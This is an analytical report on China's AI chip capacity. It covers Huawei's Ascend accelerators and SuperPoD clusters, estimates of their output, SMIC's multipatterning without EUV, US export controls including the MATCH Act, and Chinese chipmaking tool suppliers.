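Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. Caixin's *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia* (2025) reported that Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, said so openly when the 2025 roadmap came out.

Developers train a large model by dividing the work among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. A conventional server has fast links between its eight chips but a slower network to other servers, and the chips wait while data crosses that network. Huawei said at its September 2026 conference that communication takes up more than 40 percent of training time in large clusters of this kind (财经网, *华为全联接大会2026启幕*, 2026). Its solution, which it calls a SuperPoD, gives hundreds or thousands of chips fast links to each other and lets them read each other's memory directly.

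Huawei's first such system, CloudMatrix 384, came out in 2025 and connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. Its peak speed is about 300 petaflops at 16-bit precision, and Lockwood gives its price as $8.2 million, or about $21,000 per chip including networking. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it was about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips but drew about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much power. It therefore uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation.

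A country with plenty of electricity can tolerate the power use. The bigger problem is that CloudMatrix needs more than five times as many accelerators as Nvidia's rack, and Huawei is short of accelerators. Linking chips gets around the limits of a single chip but doesn't increase the number Huawei can make.

Linking also takes a lot of extra equipment. Nvidia can connect the chips inside one rack with copper cables, but copper works poorly at high speed over the distances between racks, so Huawei uses optical links. These need modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. In the full design of the Atlas 950, the next SuperPoD, 32 of the 160 cabinets contain only communications equipment. Huawei says a 960 system with 4,096 chips would have needed 48,000 ordinary optical modules, nearly twelve per chip. It plans instead to use 5,500 modules of a new design that sits beside the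 processors, which it says will save more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 134 watts per chip, more than a fifth of what an Atlas 350 card draws.

Faster links should get more useful work out of each chip. Huawei says its design raises utilisation, the share of peak speed that a cluster achieves in practice, from 20 to 35 percent in a cluster of 100,000 chips (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). At the event where it made this claim, Huawei cited a simulation with a 2.75-fold gain, which doesn't match those figures. For comparison, Meta reported 38 to 43 percent when it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100s in 2024. High utilisation is harder to reach in a larger cluster, so Huawei's 35 percent would be a good result if customers can reproduce it.

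Huawei's systems have so far turned out smaller than it planned. It announced the Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips, but the working machine it showed in July 2026 had 1,024. Convequity's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data* lists the 960 SuperPoD that Huawei planned in 2025 at 30,000 petaflops at 8-bit precision, which would take about 15,000 chips. The version announced in 2026 has 4,096 chips and about 8,000 petaflops. Huawei may still build the larger systems, but customers can't yet buy anything close to the full-size Atlas 950, which Huawei compared favourably in 2025 with a system Nvidia planned for 2027.

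SuperPoDs are nevertheless selling. Huawei had deployed more than 300 of the 910C systems by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) also reports the later figure. If all 1,000 are full size, they contain about 384,000 chips.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Early estimates of Huawei's output were much too low. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. The Financial Times had reported in February that Huawei made about 200,000 in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000 in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed 800,000 and called that figure very generous.

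The higher estimate of Huawei's 2025 Ascend output was accurate. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of the chips that year. The market research firm IDC counted 812,000 shipped in China, according to 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026).

| Year | Forecasts of Huawei's output | Later estimates | Nvidia, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | About 200,000 | – |
| 2025 | 200,000 at most (Kessler); 400,000 (Financial Times); 800,000 (Council on Foreign Relations) | 800,000 (Epoch AI); 812,000 (IDC) | 4.5 million |
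| 2026 | 2 million (Council on Foreign Relations) | 1.5 million (Epoch AI) | 5.9 million |

Kessler's figure was a quarter of the real one, but it may have been a reasonable estimate of the chips Huawei could make with Chinese fabs alone. If so, Huawei's stock of TSMC dies could explain most of the difference, since two million dies would have been enough for all of its 2025 output, even if every chip had been a 910C. His mistake would then have been to underestimate how many dies Huawei had already brought into China.

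Huawei's output in 2026 is a better measure of Chinese manufacturing, though it still depends partly on foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates a total of 1.5 million chips: 750,000 950PRs, 320,000 950DTs and 430,000 910Cs. The 950s depend mainly on SMIC for their logic. The 910Cs use up stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and memory currently limits Huawei's output more than logic does. Epoch AI calls the split between models uncertain, but its total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's shipping plans.

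All three chips are slower than an H100, so the 1.5 million together have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 2026 output is equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Huawei therefore produces less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or at most 6 percent using the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges.

### Training models without Nvidia

Chinese developers can now train large models from start to finish on Chinese chips, so they no longer technically need Nvidia's for this work. In 2026 the state telecoms company China Telecom did so on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, and the food-delivery company Meituan used about 50,000 domestic accelerators.

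The clusters are small compared with those of the leading American laboratories. China Telecom's cluster has about the same peak speed as 6,600 H100s. Meituan's is equivalent to about 40,000 H100s if its accelerators are as fast as the 910C, which is a guess. Huawei describes clusters of 100,000 chips as standard for training the most advanced models.

Most leading Chinese developers have not switched from Nvidia chips. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and others still train largely on them and use domestic chips more for running finished models. Running a model is easier to move to a new chip than training is, because a developer can spread the work over many small groups of chips. If one group fails, only the requests it was handling are affected. A training run ties thousands of chips together for weeks, so a fault in one chip, or in the software that connects them, can hold up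 the rest.

Software is a large part of the difficulty of moving from Nvidia's chips to Ascend. Developers usually write models in PyTorch, a framework that passes each operation to a library tuned for a particular chip. Nvidia's libraries are part of its CUDA platform, and many developers have also written their own CUDA code to speed up unusual operations. To run the same models on Ascend chips, they need equivalents in CANN, Huawei's platform. If an equivalent doesn't exist, someone has to write it, and a poorly written one can leave a capable chip idle much of the time.

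Huawei designed the 950 to reduce this work. Older Ascends applied one instruction to a long row of numbers at a time. The 950 can also run many small threads that each handle their own data, which is how programmers write code for Nvidia's chips. It can fetch data from memory in 128-byte pieces, compared with 512 bytes on older chips, so it wastes less bandwidth when a program needs small items scattered across memory. Both changes should make it easier to rewrite CUDA code for an Ascend, but neither lets the code run unaltered.

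In August 2025 Huawei also announced that it would make CANN open source. According to the company, outsiders now make up 61 percent of CANN's developers, and more than 5,200 people are active in its community each month. That is small for a platform meant to replace CUDA, which Nvidia says has millions of developers, though the two companies' figures don't measure the same thing. Huawei's cloud division said in April 2025 that it had adapted more than 160 outside models to Ascend.

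HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, argues that CUDA matters much less than it did two years ago because changes in AI model design have led developers to rely less on its special features. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has worked with Huawei's chips for more than a year and recently released tools that make Ascend and other alternatives easier to use. HiSilicon has an obvious interest in playing down CUDA, but a few large companies buy most AI chips, and each can afford engineers to rewrite its most important code. CUDA probably protects Nvidia better against losing universities and small firms than against losing a customer like DeepSeek.

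### Outselling Nvidia in China

In autumn 2026 Eric Xu said that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in Chinese sales, judging by the data Huawei had. He conceded that Chinese chips were not as fast as imported ones but said customers could count on getting them.

Nvidia was still well ahead in China in 2025, supplying 2.2 million of the about 4 million accelerators shipped there, or 55 percent, according to IDC. Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million. Huawei was the largest Chinese supplier, followed by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head with about 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlun and the chip designer Cambricon with about 116,000 each.

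TrendForce's figures are worse for Nvidia than IDC's. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports that TrendForce puts foreign suppliers' combined share of the Chinese AI server market at 34 percent in 2025 and expects it to fall to 21 percent in 2026. TrendForce expects Chinese chip suppliers' share to rise from 46 to 56 percent, and the share of chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves to rise from 20 to 23 percent. IDC counted accelerators while TrendForce looked at servers, but that hardly seems enough to explain such a large disagreement about 2025. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to meet about 86 percent of demand by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*.

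Xu's claim is plausible for 2026, mainly because Nvidia has sold so little in China. Nvidia said it had begun shipping small batches of the H200 there in its second quarter, and that they brought in less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue. Those sales could grow quickly if both the US and Chinese governments allowed it. Washington has approved licences for roughly 900,000 chips. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so 900,000 of them would match the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026.

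Huawei has not filled the gap that Nvidia left. Peddie (2026) noted in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei had openly admitted supply cannot keep up with demand. Xu said that Huawei lacked the capacity to satisfy even Chinese customers, so it would sell only small numbers of chips abroad for now. To run its models, DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of the number that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

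Chinese developers have complained about the shortage for years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that his team used most of its computing power to serve customers, while OpenAI could put a huge amount into research on its next generation of models.

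## SMIC's advanced chips made without EUV machines

SMIC makes its advanced chips, including most of the logic for Huawei's newest Ascends, on immersion DUV machines, mostly from ASML. Its best process now packs transistors about as tightly as one that TSMC put into production in 2020. Doing this without EUV takes more steps, costs more, and ruins more chips. But most Chinese companies can still buy the older machines, and ASML still services the ones already in China, so output keeps growing.

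### Printing lines finer than the machine allows

If a lithography machine prints two lines too close together, they blur into one. The distance from one line to the next is called the pitch. In theory, the smallest pitch is the wavelength of the light divided by twice the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. Immersion DUV machines use 193 nm light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so their limit is about 71 nm, though in practice chipmakers keep the pitch near 80 nm. EUV machines use 13.5 nm light, and their theoretical limit is about 20 nm.

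SMIC needs much finer lines than 80 nm. The finest wires in the Kirin 9030, a phone chip it makes for Huawei, have a pitch of 32.5 nm, according to a teardown by Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* To print them, SMIC uses multipatterning, which builds up one fine pattern in several passes. The form that best fits the teardown works like this:

1. The lithography machine prints a row of temporary ridges at a pitch of, say, 80 nm.
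2. A deposition tool coats the ridges with a thin film. An etching tool then strips the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sides of each ridge.
3. Another etch removes the ridges. Two thin walls remain for every ridge, at a pitch of 40 nm.
4. The fab uses the walls as a stencil to etch the layer below. If it needs finer lines, it first treats the walls as new ridges and repeats steps 2 and 3, which brings the pitch down to 20 nm.

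Double patterning halves the pitch (the distance between repeated features) once, and quadruple patterning halves it twice. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC used quadruple patterning for the finest wires and for the fins, the thin upright strips of silicon that carry current through each transistor. For the fins, SMIC probably printed ridges at a 128 nm pitch and divided it by four to get 32 nm. Double patterning can just achieve the 38 and 40 nm pitches of the next two layers of wiring.

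This method produces only long parallel lines. To make a circuit, the fab has to cut the lines in the right places, and the cuts are often too close together to print in one exposure. Each additional set of cuts needs its own mask and another pass through the lithography machine, and must line up with the existing pattern to within a few nanometres.

Every extra pass costs money for masks and materials, takes up time on several machines and keeps the wafer in the fab longer. It also gives the fab another chance to misplace a cut or leave a speck of dirt, and the resulting losses compound. If each pass ruined 1 percent of the dies (an assumed figure), twenty extra passes would ruin about 18 percent.

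### From wafers to accelerators

Suppose SMIC starts 10,000 wafers a month for Huawei's Ascend 910C. Each 910C needs two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and about 80 such dies fit on a standard 300 mm wafer. The wafer starts and both yields in this table are assumptions, and the calculation assumes no packaging losses.

| | 40 percent yield | 20 percent yield |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started per month | 10,000 | 10,000 |
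| Dies | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Working dies | 320,000 | 160,000 |
| Accelerators per month | 160,000 | 80,000 |

At half the yield, SMIC would have to start 20,000 wafers a month to make 160,000 accelerators. For comparison, Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output in 2026 averages 125,000 accelerators a month.

The simplest yield model assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random. The yield is then e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. A 40 percent yield on the 910C's dies implies about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, the yield would be 58 percent on a 400-square-millimetre die like the Ascend 950's, and 82 percent on a 140-square-millimetre phone chip like the Kirin 9030. If the defect density doubled, the phone chip's yield would still be 68 percent, but the 910C's would drop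 to 16 percent. SMIC could therefore supply plenty of good phone chips while struggling to make accelerators.

SMIC does not publish its yields. The Financial Times reported in early 2024 that SMIC's yield on advanced chips was less than a third of TSMC's, and that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more. A year later the newspaper reported that the yield on Huawei's latest AI chips had reached nearly 40 percent, up from about 20 percent. Both reports cited unnamed sources. A yield figure also depends on what counts as a working die, since Huawei can sell dies with some cores switched off.

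### The record so far

SMIC was shipping its first 7 nm-class chips, made on a process called N+1, by 2022. In late 2023 Huawei released the Kirin 9000s, the phone chip that alarmed Washington, on the improved N+2 process. TSMC had made the chip's predecessor at 5 nm, so Huawei went back a manufacturing generation to get a domestic supplier. Huawei's next two phone chips, the Kirin 9010 and 9020, also used N+2.

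Observers repeatedly expected a 5 nm chip from SMIC. In 2025 some speculated that Huawei's Kirin X90 laptop chip was one, but TechInsights took it apart and found that SMIC had again used its N+2 process. The next process, N+3, arrived that autumn in the Kirin 9030. Ahmad and Wagner classify N+3 as a third generation of 7 nm. They compared it with TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV. The N+2 figures here are calculated from the percentage changes they give.

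| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Huawei phone chip | Late 2023 | Late 2025 | – |
| Million transistors per square millimetre | About 93 | 113 | 108 |
| Pitch of the finest wires | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Patterning of those wires | Probably double | Quadruple | Double |

N+3 is slightly denser than N6 but harder to make, and Ahmad and Wagner judge it less mature and more expensive. N+3 is also well behind the processes Huawei's competitors use now. Apple's low-power phone core does 20 percent more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core design, but Apple's chips also use newer TSMC processes that waste less power.

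Teardowns are strong evidence about transistor sizes and density, and they can show whether a layer needed double or quadruple patterning, but not what kind of light printed it. Nobody has found an EUV machine in a Chinese production fab, and ASML has never shipped one to China, so DUV is by far the most likely explanation. Teardowns also cover only chips that worked well enough to sell, so they can't reveal yield, cost or capacity. Evidence about those comes from unnamed sources and analysts' models.

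In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, and that one fab dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would open around the end of 2025 and two more in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, most of which uses logic chips made by SMIC, suggests that a large expansion did take place. Capacity is also spreading beyond SMIC. Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese contract manufacturer, which would make sanctions aimed at SMIC alone less effective.

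SMIC probably won't have a true equivalent of TSMC's 5 nm process until N+4. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre without EUV, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm, by shrinking several dimensions at once. At least one more layer of wiring would then need quadruple patterning. Each change is plausible, but they expect the combination to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3. They also sketch an N+5 at 164 million, which would move the power wiring to the back of the chip. TSMC started 5 nm production in 2020, so if an N+4 chip arrived in 2028, it would be eight years behind.

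### The machines SMIC can still get

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, when it had no prospect of buying EUV machines. The United States and the Netherlands block exports of the newest immersion models to all of China. They restrict older models only for certain companies and fabs, and most other Chinese buyers can still order them. The older models print coarser patterns more slowly or less accurately, but fabs can use them for multipatterning too.

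*The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that equipment sales to China are a bigger threat than China's efforts to build its own EUV machine. It reports that ASML sold 70 percent of its immersion DUV machines to Chinese customers in 2024. Chinese firms bought $38 billion of equipment that year from the five largest American and allied suppliers, 66 percent more than in 2022, when Washington imposed countrywide controls. A blacklisted fab can keep using machines it bought before the rules changed, and CNAS says it can also get new ones illegally through companies that are free to buy them.

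*In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, similarly argues that the EUV ban has held. It attributes Huawei's ability to make millions of AI chips to the previous generation of ASML machines.

TSMC made its first 7 nm chips on immersion DUV machines in 2018, and Intel used quadruple patterning at about the same time. SMIC therefore had proof that the method worked, and it could buy similar equipment. SMIC's engineers deserve credit for N+3, where they used quadruple patterning on wires that TSMC's N6 process prints with double patterning. Chinese skill explains much of the gain in density since 2023, but SMIC could not have produced those chips in large numbers without foreign machines.

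Fedasiuk and Torres are less convincing when they say that the older machines are helping Beijing narrow the gap in AI hardware. China is making more and better chips, but Ahmad and Wagner conclude that it is not catching up with TSMC, Intel and Samsung in manufacturing technology, and Nvidia's lead in performance per chip is growing.

China may already have enough lithography machines for a much larger AI chip industry. If one machine exposes 3,000 wafers a day and each advanced wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, the machine could handle about 2,250 wafers a month. Twenty machines could handle 45,000, several times as many as in the Ascend example above. Many of the machines China has imported probably make memory and older kinds of chip, and moving them would disrupt that production. SMIC would also need more etching, deposition and inspection tools. Even so, a ban on new sales would take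 years to have much effect if the existing machines kept running.

Chipmaking tools need constant maintenance. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron have full-time staff at Chinese fabs who calibrate the tools, replace worn parts and fix breakdowns. The US government bars Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from doing this work at advanced Chinese fabs. The Dutch and Japanese governments still allow their companies to do it, even on tools that the companies can no longer sell to those fabs.

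### The MATCH Act

A bill in the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would close most of this gap. It has four main provisions:

- It would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to the whole of China. An earlier draft also banned equipment for cryogenic etching, but the amended bill dropped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.
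- It would write restrictions on five Chinese chip companies, including SMIC, into law, so a future president could not lift them alone.
- It would cut off servicing and parts at advanced Chinese fabs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), the text as introduced, asks allied governments to require licences for this work and to refuse them.
- It would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they didn't, Washington would apply its own rules to their companies through the foreign direct product rule.

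Members of both parties introduced the bill on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Its supporters have since tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress wants to pass before the end of the year. But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, has said the proposal is too broad and may slip to next year if Congress can't amend it soon, IO+ reported on 8 December in *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

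The Dutch government is lobbying hard against the MATCH Act. Its foreign ministry called controls that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, though the share has since fallen to about a fifth. JPMorgan estimates that the bill would reduce ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10 percent (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*).

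How much the bill would hurt SMIC depends mostly on servicing, and experts disagree about how long the machines would last without it. CNAS expects the Chinese fleet to degrade significantly within a year, and cites an unnamed expert who says the machines need servicing by ASML about every six months. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that supports the bill, thinks the machines could become obsolete within a few years.

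ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would stop running. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers locally, and those engineers could stay and do the same work for the fabs at higher pay. Parts are a more serious problem. For example, the laser that produces a DUV machine's light wears out, and the main suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. The Chinese company RSLaser might replace them, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of many parts. Machines would probably fail gradually, and the newest and most demanding ones would be the hardest to keep accurate. Multipatterning makes the loss of accuracy worse, because even a small error affects every additional pass.

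Opponents say the bill would speed up the development of Chinese tools, an argument Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, made in October. CNAS replies that one more restriction won't change China's long-standing goal of self-sufficiency, and that China has a limited number of skilled lithography engineers, so any who have to keep old machines running can't also build new ones.

CNAS is probably right that Beijing's goal won't change, but a ban might change which machines Chinese fabs buy. A fab that can buy a proven ASML machine has little reason to risk its yield on a domestic one. If it can't, the domestic toolmaker gains a production line on which to find and fix faults. This should help Chinese toolmakers most where their tools are already nearly good enough, which ChinaTalk thinks is true in etching and deposition. In lithography, Chinese fabs have no proven domestic immersion machine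 to switch to, so a ban would hurt them more at first and help domestic suppliers more slowly. Congress has limited the countrywide ban to immersion DUV, which somewhat weakens the objection that bans help Chinese toolmakers.

Delay also helps SMIC. Chinese fabs have known about the bill since April, and its 150-day deadline would give them several more months to order machines and stockpile parts.

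### LogicFolding

Huawei hopes a technique called LogicFolding will make up for its lack of more advanced manufacturing nodes. He Tingbo, who runs its chip division, presented the technique in May 2026. Chipmakers already stack memory on logic, but Huawei wants to split a single block of logic, such as a processor core, between two dies and bond them face to face with very fine copper connections. Signals that would otherwise cross the block sideways can then take a short vertical path, which saves time and energy.

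Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. TSMC plans to mass-produce 1.4 nm chips from 2028, so Huawei would be about three years behind even if it succeeded (Quartz, 2026).

The comparison also favours Huawei because it counts the transistors in every layer but only the area of one. Ahmad and Wagner put Huawei's 2031 target at 295 million transistors per square millimetre. Using the same method, they calculate a theoretical 460 million in 2026 for AMD's MI450X, an AI accelerator that stacks two TSMC-made dies. TSMC has mass-produced stacked chips since 2022, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026). Huawei's competitors can therefore also stack chips, and each of their layers is denser.

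Huawei released a first version of its stacked chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in September 2026 and says it improves the performance of its flagship phones by 42 percent (Li and Ma, 2026, *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*). The Mate 90 series followed on 1 October, but only the most expensive phone in the main line-up, the Pro Max, has the stacked chip. The others use the Kirin 9030 and 9035 (Chu, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*). Huawei may want to set its best phone apart, but the choice would also make sense if stacked chips were expensive or scarce.

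*Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) describes what a laboratory found when it cut the chip open for the video channel Geekerwan. The upper die appears to use N+3 and the lower one N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. Major blocks span both dies, but most of a core's calculating circuits are on the upper die, while its caches, the small memories that hold data it needs soon, are on the lower one. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) also describes the lower die as mostly cache and input/output circuits. AMD already sells chips with cache on a separate bonded die. Huawei's connections between dies are much denser than AMD's, but Huawei has not yet stacked much logic on top of other logic.

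The published density figures are hard to compare. According to TrendForce, a Chinese outlet reported 238 million transistors per square millimetre for the new Kirin, 53.5 percent more than the Kirin 9030 Pro. That implies about 155 million for the older chip, but Ahmad and Wagner measured its N+3 process at 113 million. If the 53.5 percent increase is right, the new chip would have about 174 million by their measure. Spread over two dies of equal size, that would be about 87 million per square millimetre of silicon, less than N+3 has in a single layer.

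So LogicFolding can make a chip smaller, faster and more efficient, but it doesn't get more transistors out of each wafer. A stacked chip uses two dies where an ordinary one uses one, and the bonding can fail. Again assuming a 60 percent yield for each die, if SMIC bonded them without testing them first, only 36 percent of the pairs would have two working dies. Testing first would avoid most of that loss, but it makes the bonding slower and more complicated.

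In a phone, where space and battery life are limited, the extra silicon may be worth it. An AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, and stacked logic is harder to cool because one hot layer sits on top of another. When LogicFolding reaches the Ascend line, around 2030, Huawei may have a more efficient accelerator, but each one will require even more wafers from SMIC.

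## Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools

SMIC's multipatterning shifts much of the work of making fine lines from lithography machines to deposition and etching tools. Chinese companies have had far more success replacing these tools and wafer-cleaning tools than replacing lithography or inspection machines. Domestic suppliers provided somewhere between a fifth and a third of the equipment Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from about a tenth three years earlier. But most of this domestic equipment probably went into production lines for older kinds of chips.

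### Why some tools are easier to replace

Deposition tools add thin films to the wafer. In chemical vapour deposition, gases react on the wafer's surface and leave a solid film. In physical vapour deposition, the tool knocks atoms off a block of material, and they settle on the wafer. Atomic layer deposition builds the film one layer of atoms at a time, which the most advanced chips need. Etching tools then carve the pattern with liquid chemicals or, for fine features, with an electrically charged gas called plasma (dry etching). Cleaning tools remove leftover photoresist and particles. Inspection and metrology tools detect defects and measure lines and films, so engineers can tell which step is going wrong.

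Chipmaking involves many etching, deposition and cleaning steps, and some leave a fair amount of room for error. A new supplier can start with coarse steps on an old process and move on to more demanding ones. Much of a tool's performance also depends on its recipe (the gases, pressure, power and timing), which the supplier and fab can tune together.

Chinese toolmakers had other advantages. Naura, the largest of them, also makes solar-cell equipment, which is similar to chipmaking equipment but less sophisticated, as Gregory Allen notes in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Engineers who had worked at Lam Research and Applied Materials founded Naura's rival AMEC, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). Until October 2022, Allen writes, Chinese toolmakers could generally buy American parts and expert advice legally.

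Lithography is harder to enter, since even a basic machine needs excellent optics. Inspection is hard because the tool has to find flaws smaller than the circuit lines, and a fab with an unreliable tool can't tell which step is ruining its chips. In 2021 CSET, the Georgetown research centre, judged Chinese toolmakers especially weak in lithography and inspection. An analyst told Fortune (2025) that China still had no alternative to KLA's measuring tools and that its fabs would "do anything" to get them.

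The table shows how far Chinese suppliers have come with each type of tool. The world shares come from CSET's analysis of TechInsights data. The domestic shares come from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* and, for stripping and cleaning, from Reuters.

| Tool | Chinese share of world sales, 2019 | Chinese share of world sales, 2024 | Domestic share of Chinese purchases, 2025 |
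|---|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | 2% | 11% | Over 40% (all etching) |
| Deposition | 2% | 7% | Over 40% |
| Photoresist stripping | 18% | 35% | About 50% (with cleaning) |
| Metrology and inspection | – | – | 25% |
| Lithography | – | At most 4% | 18% |

Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. China's strong position in stripping rests largely on Mattson Technology, an American company that a Beijing investor bought in 2016. In atomic layer deposition, Chinese firms had less than 1 percent of the world market in 2024. The 25 percent for metrology is probably mostly simpler instruments, judging by Fortune's reporting that year.

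The overall domestic share is also uncertain. China's semiconductor industry association put it at 35 percent for 2025, while TrendForce's *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20* (2026) cites analysts' estimates of 20 to 30 percent. The lower range fits the companies' accounts better. Naura, AMEC and the cleaning specialist ACM Research had combined revenue of about $8.5 billion in 2025, including some from Naura's other products. China spent $49.5 billion on fab equipment in 2024. If it spent $45 billion in 2025, those three firms supplied less than a fifth of it, and other Chinese toolmakers would have had to sell another $7 billion for the domestic share to reach 35 percent.

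The 35 percent figure would exceed the 30 percent target in Made in China 2025, but the 2015 roadmap applied that target to equipment for 20 to 14 nm chips. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, suggests the gains come mostly from tools for older nodes.

### Naura, AMEC and Piotech

Naura sells a broad range of tools, AMEC mainly makes etchers, and Piotech specialises in deposition. Naura's revenue was already growing fast before the controls of October 2022, and its growth has slowed since. Revenue rose from 6 billion yuan in 2020 to about 15 billion in 2022 and 30 billion in 2024, based on figures in Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* and Quartr's *NAURA Technology Group (002371) H2 2024 earnings summary*. In 2025 it reached 39 billion yuan, or about $5.8 billion.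 Annual growth was more than 50 percent before the controls, about 43 percent in the following two years and 31 percent in 2025. It fell to 25 percent in the first half of 2026 (Li 2026, *China chip equipment maker Naura posts 25% revenue growth*).

AMEC's revenue has grown by an average of more than 35 percent a year for 13 years, most of them before October 2022. It reached 12.4 billion yuan in 2025, according to Quartr's *Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (688012) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Piotech started much smaller, and its revenue grew 13-fold between 2020 and 2025. It gained nearly all of its share of the world market for chemical vapour deposition in 2023 and 2024, so its rise fits the timing of the controls better than Naura's or AMEC's.

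Market share is a better test than percentage growth, because growth usually slows as a company gets bigger and the whole Chinese market was expanding. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), an investigation by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the domestic share at 6 percent in 2020 and 14 percent in 2023. Even by the lower estimates for 2025, the share kept rising, and by the higher ones it rose much faster than before.

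Naura's etchers are known to be used in production only down to 14 nm. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Naura had recently deployed them at that node and was testing them on one of SMIC's 7 nm lines. SMIC had been shipping 7 nm-class chips since 2022, so it must have built those lines mainly with foreign etchers. Naura also supplies etchers for Chinese memory chips with more than 300 layers, which are difficult to etch because the tool has to cut very deep, narrow holes.

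China Daily reports that AMEC's etchers work on 5 nm production lines. SMIC has no true 5 nm process, so any such line must belong to a foreign chipmaker, and supplying a few etchers to it would not show that AMEC could equip a whole 5 nm fab. Chinese toolmakers have only a tiny share of atomic layer deposition, which matters most at advanced nodes, and this is the clearest sign of Piotech's limits.

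A fab's weakest type of tool limits how advanced its chips can be. McGuire (2025) estimated in *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to Congress, that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than 90 nm chips, which first went on sale in 2004. Chinese etchers are good enough for far more advanced chips, but a lithography machine must first print the pattern they carve.

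### Getting Chinese fabs to buy Chinese tools

Before the controls, Chinese fabs preferred proven foreign tools, because one bad etcher can ruin a wafer that has been through hundreds of steps. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC and other Chinese fabs "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" until the American restrictions left them no choice.

The threat of being cut off could change a fab's behaviour before any control applied to it. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full-time, and the campaign led to new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. Allen points out that no significant US export control covered YMTC at the time.

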